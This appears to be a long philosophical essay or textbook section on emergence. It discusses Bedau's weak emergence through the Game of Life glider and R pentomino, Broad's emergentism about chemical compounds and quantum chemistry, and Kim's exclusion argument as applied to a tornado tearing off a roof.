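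A poor choice of parts can cause the same mistake. Suppose one gene has versions A and a, another has B and b, and each version makes up half the copies of its gene in a population. If the genes combined independently, a quarter of sperm and eggs would carry A with B. But if half the population has only A and B, and the other half has only a and b, half of sperm and eggs carry A with B, even though the gene frequencies are the same. Wimsatt notes that treating whole chromosomes as the parts comes closer to aggregativity, because genes on the same chromosome tend to stay together.

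He thinks ignorance of such interactions encourages claims that an organism is nothing but a bag of genes, and explains why early claims for the Human Genome Project were oversimplified. He expects researchers to recognise more emergence as they learn more about how parts interact. Lewes's definition implies the opposite, since an effect would stop being emergent once someone traced the steps that produced it.

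These replies give good reasons to use the conditions as a research tool, but they do less to explain how a whole can be autonomous from its parts. A property that changes when the parts change places depends on more facts about the parts than an aggregative property does. The amplifier's output at 1 volt depends on the order of the stages, so it isn't obviously independent of them. The case for the tornado's autonomy rests instead on the condition that the tornado partly meets, because it can continue while other air replaces its own.

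## A glider in the Game of Life: when only simulation will tell

An engineer can calculate what a chain of amplifiers will do before switching it on. Bedau bases his account of emergence on systems that seem to allow no such calculation. Even someone who knows everything about their parts has to follow those parts step by step to find out what the whole will do. His main example is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised and Martin Gardner popularized in a 1970 column. The player only chooses a starting pattern, and the rules determine everything that follows.

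The Game of Life takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each of them alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Time passes in ticks, and at each tick all the cells change together according to two rules:

- A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours. Otherwise it stays dead.

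Conway wanted the game's results to be hard to predict. Gardner (1983) reports in *The Game of Life, Part I* that Conway experimented for a long time to find rules under which simple patterns would change for many ticks before dying out or settling down.

### How a glider moves

The glider is a pattern of five live cells, shown here as # on a small part of the grid:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
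. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the first tick, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and come alive, one at the left of the second row and one in the bottom row. Two cells die and two come alive at each of the next three ticks. After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right.

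The cells are fixed squares that can only switch between alive and dead, so none of them has moved. Only one cell, the third in the second row, is alive at both tick 0 and tick 4, and it is dead at tick 3. The glider is a pattern that moves across fixed cells, whereas a tornado keeps its pattern while air moves through it.

### Bedau's definition

Under Bedau's 1997 definition, a macrostate is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. A macrostate is a property that consists entirely of the states of the parts and their arrangement, such as the number of live cells or the presence of a glider. The external conditions are whatever the rules do not supply, which in the Game of Life is just the starting pattern, because nothing enters the grid later and nothing happens by chance.

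Simulation means applying the rules to every part, then applying them again to the result, until the time in question. The work grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one looks. Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, contrasts this with short-cut derivations, which give a future state without the states in between. He illustrates them with a simpler game, Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive and live cells never die. A single live cell grows into a square that extends by one cell on every side at each tick, so after *t* ticks there are (2*t* + 1)² live cells. This formula gives 201² = 40,401 live cells at tick 100 without working through the first 99 ticks.

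Bedau claims that no one can take such a short cut to a weakly emergent macrostate. He imagines a calculator, modelled on the all-knowing intelligence that the mathematician Laplace described, that never makes a mistake and works far faster than any human. Even this calculator would have to go through every tick to get the answer.

### The R pentomino

Bedau's main example of a weakly emergent macrostate comes from another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino:

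```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

He asks whether it grows for ever, meaning that the number of live cells eventually exceeds any limit. Some patterns do, such as a glider gun, which sends out a new glider at regular intervals, adding five live cells to the grid each time. The R pentomino also sends out gliders, but it grows irregularly, with no obvious sign of when it will stop. When Gardner wrote his column, Conway had followed it for 460 ticks and it was still active.

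Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan of Case Western Reserve University settled the question by running the pattern further. It stops developing at tick 1,103, leaving eight blocks (squares of two by two cells), four blinkers (rows of three that flip between horizontal and vertical) and seven other small shapes that never change. This debris contains 86 live cells, and six escaping gliders bring the total to 116. The debris fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau gives this as the size of the whole stable state, but the gliders travel outwards for ever, so the live cells spread over an ever larger area even though their number stays limited.

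Even here, simulation alone cannot establish that growth has ended, because that claim covers every later tick and a simulation shows only the ticks that somebody has run. One also has to reason that blocks stay as they are, that blinkers repeat and that the departing gliders will never hit anything. Bedau's "only by simulation" must therefore mean that every derivation includes a simulation, though it can include other reasoning too.

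Bedau admits that nobody has proved that the R pentomino lacks a short cut, but he does have a related theorem. Conway showed that gliders and guns can serve as the signals and logic gates of a computer that can carry out any algorithm, so no single procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Particular patterns can still have short cuts, as a block does. Bedau replies that a claim of weak emergence can have good empirical support without a proof. That is reasonable, but the evidence is that no one has found a short cut, and the definition requires that none exists.

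### Whether a lone glider is emergent

We can predict where a glider alone on the grid will be without simulating every tick. It moves one cell down and one cell to the right every four ticks, so a glider that starts in row *r* and column *c* will be in row *r* + *n* and column *c* + *n* after 4*n* ticks. At tick 4,000,003, it will have the same shape as at tick 3, but a million cells lower and a million further right. The formula always holds because the rules are the same everywhere and the rest of the grid is empty.

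The future position of a lone glider is not weakly emergent by Bedau's test. He says that we can tell a lone glider will survive without running a simulation. This is a difficulty for anyone who treats the glider as a model case of emergence. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) counts gliders as emergent, but under a different definition, based on whether a process is expressed better at a coarser scale than at a finer one.

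The formula itself rests on a simulation of four ticks. But if needing any simulation made a property emergent, almost everything in the Game of Life would be emergent, since even showing that a block stays a block takes one tick. The philosopher Paul Hovda avoids this problem by making emergence a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a derivation needs. Roughly, the glider's position at tick four million needs four ticks of simulation, while the fate of the R pentomino needs 1,103, as far as anyone knows. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) calls Hovda's definition the most precise he knows, though he does not commit himself to any measure. The proposal fits these cases better than a sharp line does, but it gives up the idea that emergent properties form a separate class, and the amount of simulation needed may depend on what other reasoning the derivation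 is allowed to use.

A glider's origin can be emergent even when its later path is not. Bedau shows two random starting patterns, one that is producing a glider by tick 26 and one that has produced none by tick 115. He thinks that, in general, the only way to learn whether such a pattern will produce a glider is to run it. Bedau later calls an object "backward looking" if its existence is weakly emergent. The gliders that the R pentomino produces are emergent in this sense, but an identical glider that someone draws on an empty grid is not.

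### A fact about the system or about us

Critics suspect that "only by simulation" describes the limits of whoever is calculating more than it describes the system. Bedau answers that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a short cut for the R pentomino tomorrow, we would learn that its fate had never been weakly emergent. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain supports him by drawing an analogy with irrational numbers. Nobody can write an irrational number as a ratio of two whole numbers, but this is a fact about the number, not about anyone's skill.

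Wilson has a different objection. Even if the lack of a short cut is objective, a macrostate could still be nothing more than the states of the parts. In that case, Wilson argues, the definition captures emergence only in our knowledge of the world. Berenstain replies that some limits on knowledge have their source in the world. For instance, no one can pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers, because no such pairing exists.

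The two sides are partly answering different questions. The analogies make a good case that weak emergence does not depend on human abilities, but they do not show that a glider is anything over and above its cells. Bedau does not claim that it is, and he accepts that a weakly emergent thing consists of its parts and that all its effects come from theirs. He does hold that some weakly emergent things have an autonomy that is ontological and not just a matter of our knowledge, but he bases this on macro-level regularities rather than on the lack of a short cut. Wilson wants an account on which the whole has some autonomy of its own. Being hard to derive does not give the whole that autonomy, and she denies that a macro-level pattern is enough.

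### Noise and compressibility

Bedau's definition also counts some states as emergent that nobody would call emergent. Suppose a random field of cells passes through a series of random states and ends in another random state. If we can find out which cells will be alive at the end only by simulation, the final arrangement is weakly emergent, even though it has no pattern. Berenstain therefore also requires the macrostate to be compressible, which means that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell. For example, a million dead cells are highly compressible, because the phrase "a million dead cells" describes them all.

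Berenstain's condition excludes less than she intends. She illustrates it with a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black, and says that naming the black cells takes only 29 bits instead of 144. But picking out one cell among 144 takes more than seven bits, so naming 28 of them separately would take about 200. A better code numbers all the possible arrangements of 28 black cells and gives the number of the right one, which takes about 100 bits. The grid is therefore compressible, but so is any random scatter of 28 black cells. A similar code also compresses a random starting field that Bedau uses, with 50 by 50 cells and 30 per cent of them alive, from 2,500 bits to about 2,200. Berenstain concedes that her threshold is very low but thinks it excludes noise. In fact, it excludes only noise in which live and dead cells are about equally common.

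A further difficulty is that she measures compressibility by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pattern. At tick 500 the R pentomino looks like a mess, but a short program can produce it, using only Conway's rules, the five starting cells and the number 500. Thorén and Gerlee (2010), in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, point out that this measure gives low values to intricate objects that simple rules generate. They also describe Charles Bennett's alternative, which measures how long the shortest program has to run. This is closer to Bedau's idea, because the R pentomino's history takes a long time to work out even though its description is short.

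Berenstain has a better way to exclude noise. Following the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, she requires a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about unobserved cases. A glider passes this test and a random scatter fails it. Unfortunately, the glider passes so easily because it has a short cut.

### Autonomous explanations

Bedau compares two streams of six gliders to explain what he means by autonomy. A glider gun emits one stream, with a new glider every 46 ticks. An irregular heap of cells happens to emit the other, which is also evenly spaced. One can explain either stream by following the history of each cell involved. That is the only explanation for the heap's stream, but one can also explain the gun's stream by the fact that guns of this kind always emit gliders at regular intervals. If something had destroyed the first six gliders, the gun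 would have emitted six more. Guns made of different arrangements of cells also produce regular streams.

Bedau gives a parallel case from traffic. When a transit strike puts too many cars on the road, everyone arrives late. The histories of the individual cars explain each delay, but they don't show that other cars would have caused the same delays because traffic density had passed a critical level. Bedau concludes that such regularities belong to an objective structure at the macro-level. He thinks the autonomy of the accidental stream, however, reflects only our difficulty in following so many cells.

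Part of the argument is circular. Bedau says that the stream would have appeared even if the cells had been different, as long as they still formed a suitable gun. A critic can say the same of the heap, as long as its cells still formed a heap that emits six gliders. The better evidence is that the gun keeps working after an interruption, and that one can tell whether something is a gun without waiting for that stream.

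The gun raises a more serious problem for the definition. It returns to its original arrangement every 46 ticks, so the number of gliders it has emitted is the number of ticks divided by 46, rounded down. After 46,000 ticks it has emitted a thousand gliders and added 5,000 live cells. This formula is a short cut, so the gun's output is a poor example of weak emergence. Thorén and Gerlee object more generally that regularities at the macro-level seem to provide just the short cuts that the definition excludes, so the definition may apply only to chaotic systems of little interest.

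Bedau replies that learning a regularity by watching is not the same as deriving it from the rules. He describes a variant called 3-3 Life, in which a live cell needs exactly three live neighbours to survive. Its patterns quickly shrink to a few blinkers and still shapes, so one can safely predict that a new pattern will not grow for ever. But this prediction relies on past runs, much as we expect a rock to break a window because rocks have done so before. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found something similar in the Game of Life itself. Models based on averages predicted its overall behaviour well, but only after he fitted them to simulation data, and a model built up from the individual cells failed. Despite his title, this is not evidence of strong emergence, because Conway's rules still fix the state of every cell.

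The reply works for 3-3 Life but not for the gun, because anyone can derive the gun's formula from the rules by working through one cycle of 46 ticks. Whether an explanation is autonomous therefore doesn't depend on how much simulation is needed. The gun's stream has an autonomous explanation and needs little simulation, while the accidental stream may need a great deal and has no such explanation. The gun's explanation is autonomous because many arrangements of cells would produce the same result, whether or not that result is easy to calculate.

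### Whether a tornado meets the definition

Bedau names vortices among the plausible candidates for weak emergence. Whether a tornado qualifies depends on which fact about it one wants to derive. Predicting whether a particular storm will produce a tornado next Tuesday is like predicting the fate of the R pentomino. Meteorologists' programs simulate the motion of the air step by step, and nobody has found a formula that would let them skip the steps or proved that none exists. Meteorologists also lack the complete starting data that a player of the Game of Life has, but this does not count against weak emergence, because the definition concerns what would follow from complete information.

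The choice of parts matters more for air than for the Game of Life. A program that computes the wind at points 80 metres apart does not track individual molecules. The program is a simulation if the parts are parcels of air, but an enormous short cut if they are molecules. Bedau allows that a property could be weakly emergent relative to one choice of parts and not to another, though he knows of this only as an abstract possibility. The formation of a tornado may be a real case, if such programs can become accurate enough to predict it.

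The general laws of vortices do not meet the definition. The formula for a tornado's central pressure follows in a few lines from ordinary mechanics and an assumed wind profile. It holds for any vortex with that profile, no matter how the vortex formed, just as the glider's formula holds for any glider with empty space ahead of it.

Meteorologists learned how often supercells produce tornadoes by counting the ones that did. Bedau describes the same method for finding the chance that a random field in the Game of Life will soon produce a glider. One runs many fields and counts those that do. He thinks there is generally no other way to discover such laws.

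## A chemical compound: whether a whole can have powers its parts do not fix

Conway's two rules determine what happens to every pattern in the Game of Life, however long it takes to work out. Strong emergentists think that some wholes in nature follow an additional law, which applies only when their parts are arranged in a particular way. On their view, even someone with unlimited computing power could not work out what such a whole does from the laws that govern its parts elsewhere. From Mill's time until the late 1920s, the leading example was the chemical compound.

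### Effects that add and effects that do not

When two forces push one body, each has its full effect, even if they cancel out. Mill compares this to a reservoir with a stream running in and a drain running out. If the two flows are equal, the water ends at the level where it started, as it would if the drain ran alone for half an hour and then the stream ran alone for half an hour. He calls this the composition of causes. Because it lets people predict a joint effect from the separate ones, he thought mechanics could proceed by deduction.

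In chemistry, the effects of separate substances are a poor guide to the effects of their combination. Acetic acid, which makes vinegar sour, combines with lead to form a sweet poison called sugar of lead. Two liquids can form a solid when mixed. Mill calls the laws of such combinations heteropathic, meaning that they are not formed by combining the laws of the separate causes.

Mill still hoped that chemistry would become deductive. He thought there might be a constant relation between the properties of compounds and those of their elements, which would let chemists predict a compound's properties before making it. Effects that don't add can still be predictable, like the output of an amplifier with a voltage limit, so strong emergence requires more than a failure to add. Broad tried to specify what else it requires.

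### Broad's criterion

Broad considers a whole made of parts A, B and C in a relation R, which he writes as R(A, B, C). Every whole of this form has certain characteristic properties. These properties are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of other forms.

The words "even in theory" exclude properties that are merely hard to predict. Broad imagines a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and sees the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemical compounds are emergent, even the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride without observing a sample. The fate of the R pentomino is not emergent in this sense, because the archangel could work it out by running all 1,103 ticks.

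Without the words "in other wholes", every whole would count as emergent, even a clock, because knowledge of isolated parts is never enough to deduce how a whole will behave. Suppose two taps fill a tank, and we know how much water each delivers when it runs alone. It doesn't follow logically that together they deliver the sum, and if they share a pipe they may deliver less. We need a law for how the separate flows combine, and we can learn it only by observing taps that run together. The same is true of two forces acting on one body.

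With the clause, the clock is not emergent, because someone who has never seen a clock can study springs, wheels and pendulums in other machines and work out how it must behave. Broad thought silver chloride was different, as far as anyone knew in 1925. Chemists could study silver, chlorine and all the other compounds of both without learning what silver chloride would be like. They knew some general laws, such as that a certain grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen atoms makes a compound acidic, but they had discovered these by comparing actual compounds.

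Broad nevertheless held that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, meaning that the properties appear when, and only when, the two elements combine in the right proportions and relations. He denied only that this regularity, which he called "unique and ultimate", follows from any wider law. The two claims are compatible. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, fixes the attraction between two bodies from their masses and distance, although Newton did not derive the law from anything more basic. Broad's basic laws differ from Newton's in that each connects one level of organisation with the next, and scientists can discover such a law only after coming across an example of the higher level.

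He was cautious about whether such laws exist in chemistry. He thought it very probable that all atoms consist of electrically charged particles, and he admitted that a law might seem emergent only because scientists knew too little about microscopic structure or were not good enough at mathematics.

### How quantum mechanics explains the bond

Common salt was another of Broad's examples, and a short calculation now explains much of why its atoms bind. Removing the outermost electron from a sodium atom takes 5.14 electronvolts, a unit of energy suited to single atoms. A chlorine atom releases 3.61 electronvolts when it gains an electron. Moving the electron from one atom to the other therefore costs 1.53 electronvolts, but it leaves the atoms with opposite charges. At a distance of 0.236 nanometres, their electrical attraction releases 1.44 ÷ 0.236 = 6.10 electronvolts, so the total is:

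energy released = 6.10 − 5.14 + 3.61 = 4.57 electronvolts.

The measured value for a single molecule of salt vapour is a little over 4.2 electronvolts. The estimate is too high mainly because it ignores the repulsion between the two atoms' inner electrons. The distance comes from measurements of salt itself, but every other number comes from separate atoms or from the law of attraction between any two charges. Physicists can also calculate the distance from quantum mechanics, which explains why sodium gives up only one electron, since removing a second would take about 47 electronvolts.

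Two hydrogen atoms are a harder case, because neither gives its electron to the other. In 1927 the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, to two hydrogen nuclei and two electrons. They found that if the electrons have opposite spins (spin is a quantum property with two possible values), both can spread over the two nuclei. The energy then falls as the atoms approach, reaching a minimum at a certain distance. If the spins are the same, the atoms repel each other. A third atom cannot join in the same way, because its electron would have the same spin as one of the other two.

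Heitler and London's method gives only about two thirds of the bond's measured strength. In 1968 Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated a strength that differed from the best measurement at the time by about one part in ten thousand. Gerhard Herzberg measured the bond strength again in 1970 and found that the calculation had been more accurate than the earlier measurement.

Broad would have called this explanation mechanistic, because the knowledge behind it came from "other wholes". Physicists had tested Schrödinger's equation on single hydrogen atoms and learned the rule about spins from the light that other atoms emit. Chemists rely on approximations for large molecules and adjust some of them to fit measurements. Nobody has deduced all of chemistry from physics, but there is little reason left to think that each compound needs its own basic law.

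The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that British emergentism, the tradition from Mill to Broad, ended because quantum mechanics explained the chemical bond. He reads the emergentists as believing in configurational forces, basic forces that only particles in certain complex arrangements can exert. In *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, McLaughlin (2024) stands by his claim that such forces are compatible with Schrödinger's equation, which leaves open what forces there are. So he thinks the emergentists lost their evidence but made no philosophical mistake.

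Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute this history, arguing that philosophical criticism contributed to the decline in the 1920s and 1930s. They may be right about why philosophers lost interest, but the calculations for salt and hydrogen still weaken the argument from chemistry.

### Isomers and molecular structure

The present dispute is about whether physics fixes a molecule's structure. Isomers are compounds whose molecules contain the same atoms in different arrangements. Broad mentions acetone and propionaldehyde, whose molecules each have three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. The oxygen is attached to the middle carbon in acetone and to an end carbon in propionaldehyde, and the two substances behave very differently.

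Applying Schrödinger's equation to a molecule requires its Hamiltonian, an expression for the total energy of its particles, which comes from their motion and the electrical forces between them. Acetone and propionaldehyde have the same Hamiltonian because they consist of the same ten nuclei and 32 electrons. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure, Emergence and Chemical Bonding*, describes this as a long-standing problem because it means that nobody can strictly derive a molecule's structure from quantum mechanics. In practice, chemists choose positions for the nuclei, hold them fixed, and calculate what the electrons will do. The philosopher Robin Hendry objects that this calculation presupposes the structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks molecular structure may well be strongly emergent.

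An obvious reply is that a Hamiltonian does not describe the state of the particles. The glider and the R pentomino obey the same rules and each start with five live cells, but they develop differently because their cells are in different places. Acetone and propionaldehyde could likewise be two states of the same set of particles. Chemists can calculate the energy of many arrangements of the nuclei, and each isomer corresponds to an arrangement with lower energy than the arrangements near it.

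This reply is not enough, because nuclei are quantum particles and, unlike cells on a grid, need not have definite positions. Some molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms with equal energy. The lowest-energy state of such a molecule in isolation is an equal combination of both forms, yet chemists normally find one or the other.

Scerri suggests that Hendry overlooks a molecule's surroundings. Real molecules constantly interact with other molecules and with light, and these interactions may help fix their structure. If so, a molecule's structure would depend on more than its own parts, much as a tornado depends on its storm, but it would not need a new law. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the details of Scerri's proposal assume a particular interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a combined state really collapses into a single one, and it considers the dispute unresolved.

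Hendry has identified a real gap in the derivation, which does not explain how quantum possibilities turn into one definite result. This problem affects all quantum systems, not just molecules. Chalmers thought that if any whole has its own power to move its parts, this is the most likely place to find it. But so far the argument from isomers has not identified any behaviour of a molecule that conflicts with the physics of its particles and their surroundings.

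### The bent shape of water

Yates (2016), in *Demystifying emergence*, defends strong emergence in chemistry without the gap. A water molecule is bent, with an angle of about 104.5 degrees between its two bonds. The oxygen end is slightly negative and the hydrogen ends are slightly positive. This separation of charge is the molecule's dipole moment. It makes water molecules line up in an electric field and helps to keep water liquid at room temperature. If each bond contributes about 1.5 debye, the usual unit, the total is:

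dipole moment = 2 × 1.5 × cos(52.25°) ≈ 1.84 debye.

In a straight molecule, the two contributions would cancel. Chemists get the figure of 1.5 by working backwards from the measured total of about 1.85, so the calculation illustrates how much the angle matters but does not test the theory.

Yates contrasts the molecule's shape with properties defined by what they do, such as being a painkiller. Whatever chemical makes a pill a painkiller must already have the power to relieve pain, so being a painkiller adds no power of its own. Being bent, however, is defined only by geometry. Many exact arrangements of particles would give a molecule the same bent shape, and Yates argues that the molecule has its dipole moment because of the shape rather than the particular arrangement. This makes the shape strongly emergent on his definition. He adds that the shape produces no new force, obeys no special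 law and can be deduced from basic physics.

Broad would therefore not call the shape emergent, and it isn't strongly emergent in the sense of adding something that physics leaves unfixed. Yates denies that the effects of the shape are a sum of the effects of the particles' properties. But the dipole moment is itself a sum of contributions in different directions, and Mill's two forces combine in the same way. Another objection, from the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that the shape might not be needed to explain anything if the effects, like the causes, were described in terms of particles. The shape would be needed only to explain the effects as chemists describe them, which is typical of weak emergence.

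Yates and Hendry also disagree about whether physics fixes the structure of a water molecule. Yates assumes that it does and argues that the structure has new powers anyway, whereas Hendry doubts that it does.

### Whether new powers collapse into old ones

Broad noticed two ways to describe an emergent compound such as silver chloride. We can say either that silver always had a hidden property that appears only when it combines with chlorine, or that silver has no hidden properties but a special law governs the combination. He thought the choice made little practical difference.

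Later critics developed the idea of hidden properties into what philosophers call the collapse objection. If silver and chlorine have the latent power to produce whatever silver chloride does, then every power of the compound was already in its parts. The same argument applies to any supposedly new power, so strong emergence seems to be impossible or empty.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker accepts that the powers belong to the parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that parts show some of their powers even alone or in ordinary combinations, but show their "micro-latent" powers only in combinations of a special kind. For Shoemaker, a property of the whole is emergent when micro-latent powers help to produce it.

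Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson resist the collapse. One reply, which the encyclopedia credits to them and others, is that having the power to produce something is different from having that thing's powers. Sodium and chlorine atoms can form salt, and salt can preserve meat, but it doesn't follow that a chlorine atom can preserve meat. Another reply defines a power as new relative to a stated set of basic interactions. If a compound did something that electromagnetism and the other known interactions couldn't explain, the power to do it would be new relative to those interactions, whether that power belonged to the compound or to its atoms.

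The second reply is more useful because the objection concerns what has the power, not what will happen. Even if silver has a latent power, the archangel still cannot predict the properties of silver chloride from how silver behaves in other combinations. The objection does show that "fixed by basic physics" is too vague. If basic physics includes every latent power of every particle, strong emergence is impossible by definition. Broad's clause about other wholes avoids this by counting only what someone could learn from different arrangements. How different the arrangements must be is a matter of degree, since even ordinary electrical repulsion requires at least two charges.

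### What would count as evidence

To find strong emergence, scientists would have to use laws tested on simpler systems to calculate what a complex one should do, and then observe it doing something else. The difference would have to persist after they had checked their instruments, improved the calculation and ruled out outside influences. It would also have to appear whenever the parts were in a certain arrangement and disappear when they were not. Such a discovery would still be scientific. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it to that of the weak nuclear interaction, which physicists added to their theories because the known forces could not explain some kinds of radioactive decay. But small discrepancies are weak evidence. The 1968 mismatch for the hydrogen molecule might have looked like a first sign of a new law, but a better measurement removed it.

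McLaughlin thinks there is strong evidence against configurational forces, not just a lack of evidence for them. He relies on the physicist Sean Carroll's work on quantum field theory, which describes particles and forces as fields that fill space. In this theory, each field at a point responds directly only to the other fields at that point. Physicists could add new particles and forces to the theory, but not a force that a whole arrangement exerts as a unit, because such a force would involve an entire region at once. The theory covers human brains and ordinary conditions on Earth, though not black holes or the very early universe. Wilson calls the existence of configurational forces an open empirical question that depends on experiments nobody has yet done.

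The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is sceptical of arguments like McLaughlin's. She holds that physicists have confirmed the basic laws only in small systems carefully shielded from outside influence, so their success there doesn't guarantee that the laws hold elsewhere. This is a fair warning about the limits of the evidence, but it isn't evidence of a new force. Spurrett (1999), in *The Completeness of Physics*, argues that the historical record since the nineteenth century has steadily weakened the case for emergentism and strengthened the case for causal closure, the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.

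Consciousness is the candidate philosophers defend most often, and the success of quantum chemistry does not count against it in the same way. Broad thought that even if physics explained all of chemistry, the archangel could not predict the smell of ammonia. He could work out the molecule's structure and the changes it would cause in the nose and nerves, but he could not know that anyone would smell anything unless someone told him or he had smelled ammonia himself. Defenders disagree about whether consciousness affects the brain. If it does, through a power of its own, there should be measurable departures from known physics, and nobody has found any. If it has no physical effects, no measurement of the brain could reveal it, and the case for its emergence rests entirely on arguments like Broad's.

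Nobody makes a similar claim for tornadoes. Simulations produce similar vortices without any special law, and a complete account of how the air moves leaves out nothing about the tornado, so tornadoes have no counterpart to the smell of ammonia. There are large mismatches, such as the pressure reading near Tulia, but they have possible ordinary explanations. Detecting a new force would require a far more accurate calculation than anyone can yet make for a tornado.

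## A roof torn off by a tornado: whether the whole causes anything

Suppose a tornado tears the roof off a house. If the ordinary laws for air already account for the movement of every molecule, the tornado as a whole seems to have nothing left to cause. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether the tornado removed the roof or only its molecules did.

Wind blowing over a roof lowers the pressure above it, so the air inside the house pushes up harder than the air outside pushes down. In a wind of 80 metres per second, the difference could plausibly reach 3,000 pascals. On a roof of 100 square metres, that produces a net upward force of 300,000 newtons, about the weight of 30 tonnes. The pressure comes from air molecules hitting the roof, roughly 3 × 10²⁷ per square metre every second on each side. The molecules hitting it from below exert about 3 per cent more force in total than those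 hitting it from above.

No single molecule could lift a roof, but this doesn't show that the tornado does something its molecules together don't. Wilson says the whole should be compared with a feature of the entire configuration of parts, not with any one part. The alternative to the tornado as the cause is therefore the position and velocity of every air molecule at one moment.

### Kim's exclusion argument

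The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that such a rival leaves the whole nothing of its own to cause. He was mainly concerned with mental states, such as the thirst that makes someone reach for a glass, but his argument applies equally well to tornadoes. Wilson sets it out in six premises, which in this case are:

1. Dependence: the tornado depends at every moment on the arrangement of its molecules.
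2. Reality: the tornado and the arrangement are both real.
3. Efficacy: the tornado has effects, such as the loss of the roof.
4. Distinctness: being a tornado is not the same property as having that exact arrangement.
5. Causal closure: every physical effect at the level of molecules has a sufficient cause at that level.
6. No systematic double causation: apart from coincidences, an effect does not have two distinct causes that were each enough to produce it.

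A coincidence of this kind happens when two people throw rocks at a window and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it.

The six premises cannot all be true. Efficacy implies that the tornado causes the roof's particles to fly off. Causal closure implies that something at the level of molecules, presumably the exact arrangement of the air a moment earlier, is also enough to cause this. Reality and distinctness together imply that these are two separate causes. Since every tornado depends on its molecules, everything a tornado causes would have two separate causes in this way, which the sixth premise rules out.

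The same argument applies to large-scale effects. Suppose the tornado makes the house uninhabitable. Whether a house is uninhabitable depends on where its particles are, and the arrangement of the air was enough to put them there, so it was also enough to make the house uninhabitable.

Each of the main positions avoids the contradiction by giving up a different premise.

| Position | Premise given up | Consequence for the tornado |
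|---|---|---|
| Substance dualism | Dependence | It is something separate from the air |
| Eliminativism | Reality | There are only molecules, arranged in a certain way |
| Epiphenomenalism | Efficacy | It exists but causes nothing |
| Reductive physicalism | Distinctness | It is the arrangement of the air, so there is only one cause |
| Strong emergentism | Causal closure | It has a power that the physics of its molecules does not supply |
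| Weak emergentism | No systematic double causation | It and the arrangement both cause the damage, harmlessly |

Nobody defends substance dualism about tornadoes, and strong emergentism would need evidence that tornadoes depart from known physics. Epiphenomenalism implies that tornadoes cause nothing, which is an odd view to hold when people build shelters against them. The serious dispute is between weak emergentists and those who deny that a tornado is real or that it is distinct from its parts.

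### Kim on properties of arrangement

Kim gave up distinctness. Critics objected that his argument would deprive cells, rivers and everything else larger than a particle of their effects. In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), he answered that many properties of wholes consist in having certain parts in certain relations. He called these properties micro-based. Being a water molecule, for example, consists in having two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom bonded in a particular way. Kim accepted that such properties have causal powers that no part has, as when a ten-kilogram table breaks a floor that none of its pieces would break alone.

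A micro-based property includes the parts and their relations, so it is not a separate cause that could exclude them or be excluded by them. The exclusion argument applies to two properties of the same whole, such as a person's thirst and the state of that person's brain. So Kim never claimed that only particles cause things.

The exact arrangement of the air over the house is clearly a micro-based property, but being a tornado is less clearly one, because many different arrangements of air can be a tornado and because being a tornado also depends on the storm outside the vortex.

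Kim's treatment of other multiply realisable properties suggests he would say that each instance of being a tornado has exactly the causal powers of whatever realises it. This tornado's being a tornado would then be nothing more than this air's being arranged as it is. On this view, the tornado removed the roof, and so did the molecules acting together, because these are two descriptions of the same cause.

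This answer is simple and lets the tornado have effects, but makes it harder to say what all tornadoes have in common. If being a tornado is one arrangement in South Dakota and a different one in Texas, the word "tornado" seems to express a useful concept rather than a single property. Kim accepted this sort of conclusion about mental states. But meteorologists successfully generalise about tornadoes, and weak emergentists think a shared property best explains that success.

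### Wilson's subset of powers

Wilson rejects the sixth premise. On her account, a feature of a whole is weakly emergent if it depends on a feature of the parts and has some, but not all, of that feature's causal powers. She uses "power" to mean only what having a feature can contribute to an effect in given circumstances.

The arrangement of the air can remove the roof, and it can also drop a particular grain of dust on a particular windowsill, because it includes the position and velocity of the air around that grain. Being a tornado contributes to the first effect but is too general to explain the second. The tornado therefore has fewer powers than the arrangement, so the two cannot be the same thing.

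The two rocks have separate powers that happen to break the same window, whereas the tornado and the arrangement share a single power, which is exercised once. Wilson compares this to an aeroplane landing on its wheels. The aeroplane and the wheels both cause the runway to be touched, but nobody thinks it is touched twice.

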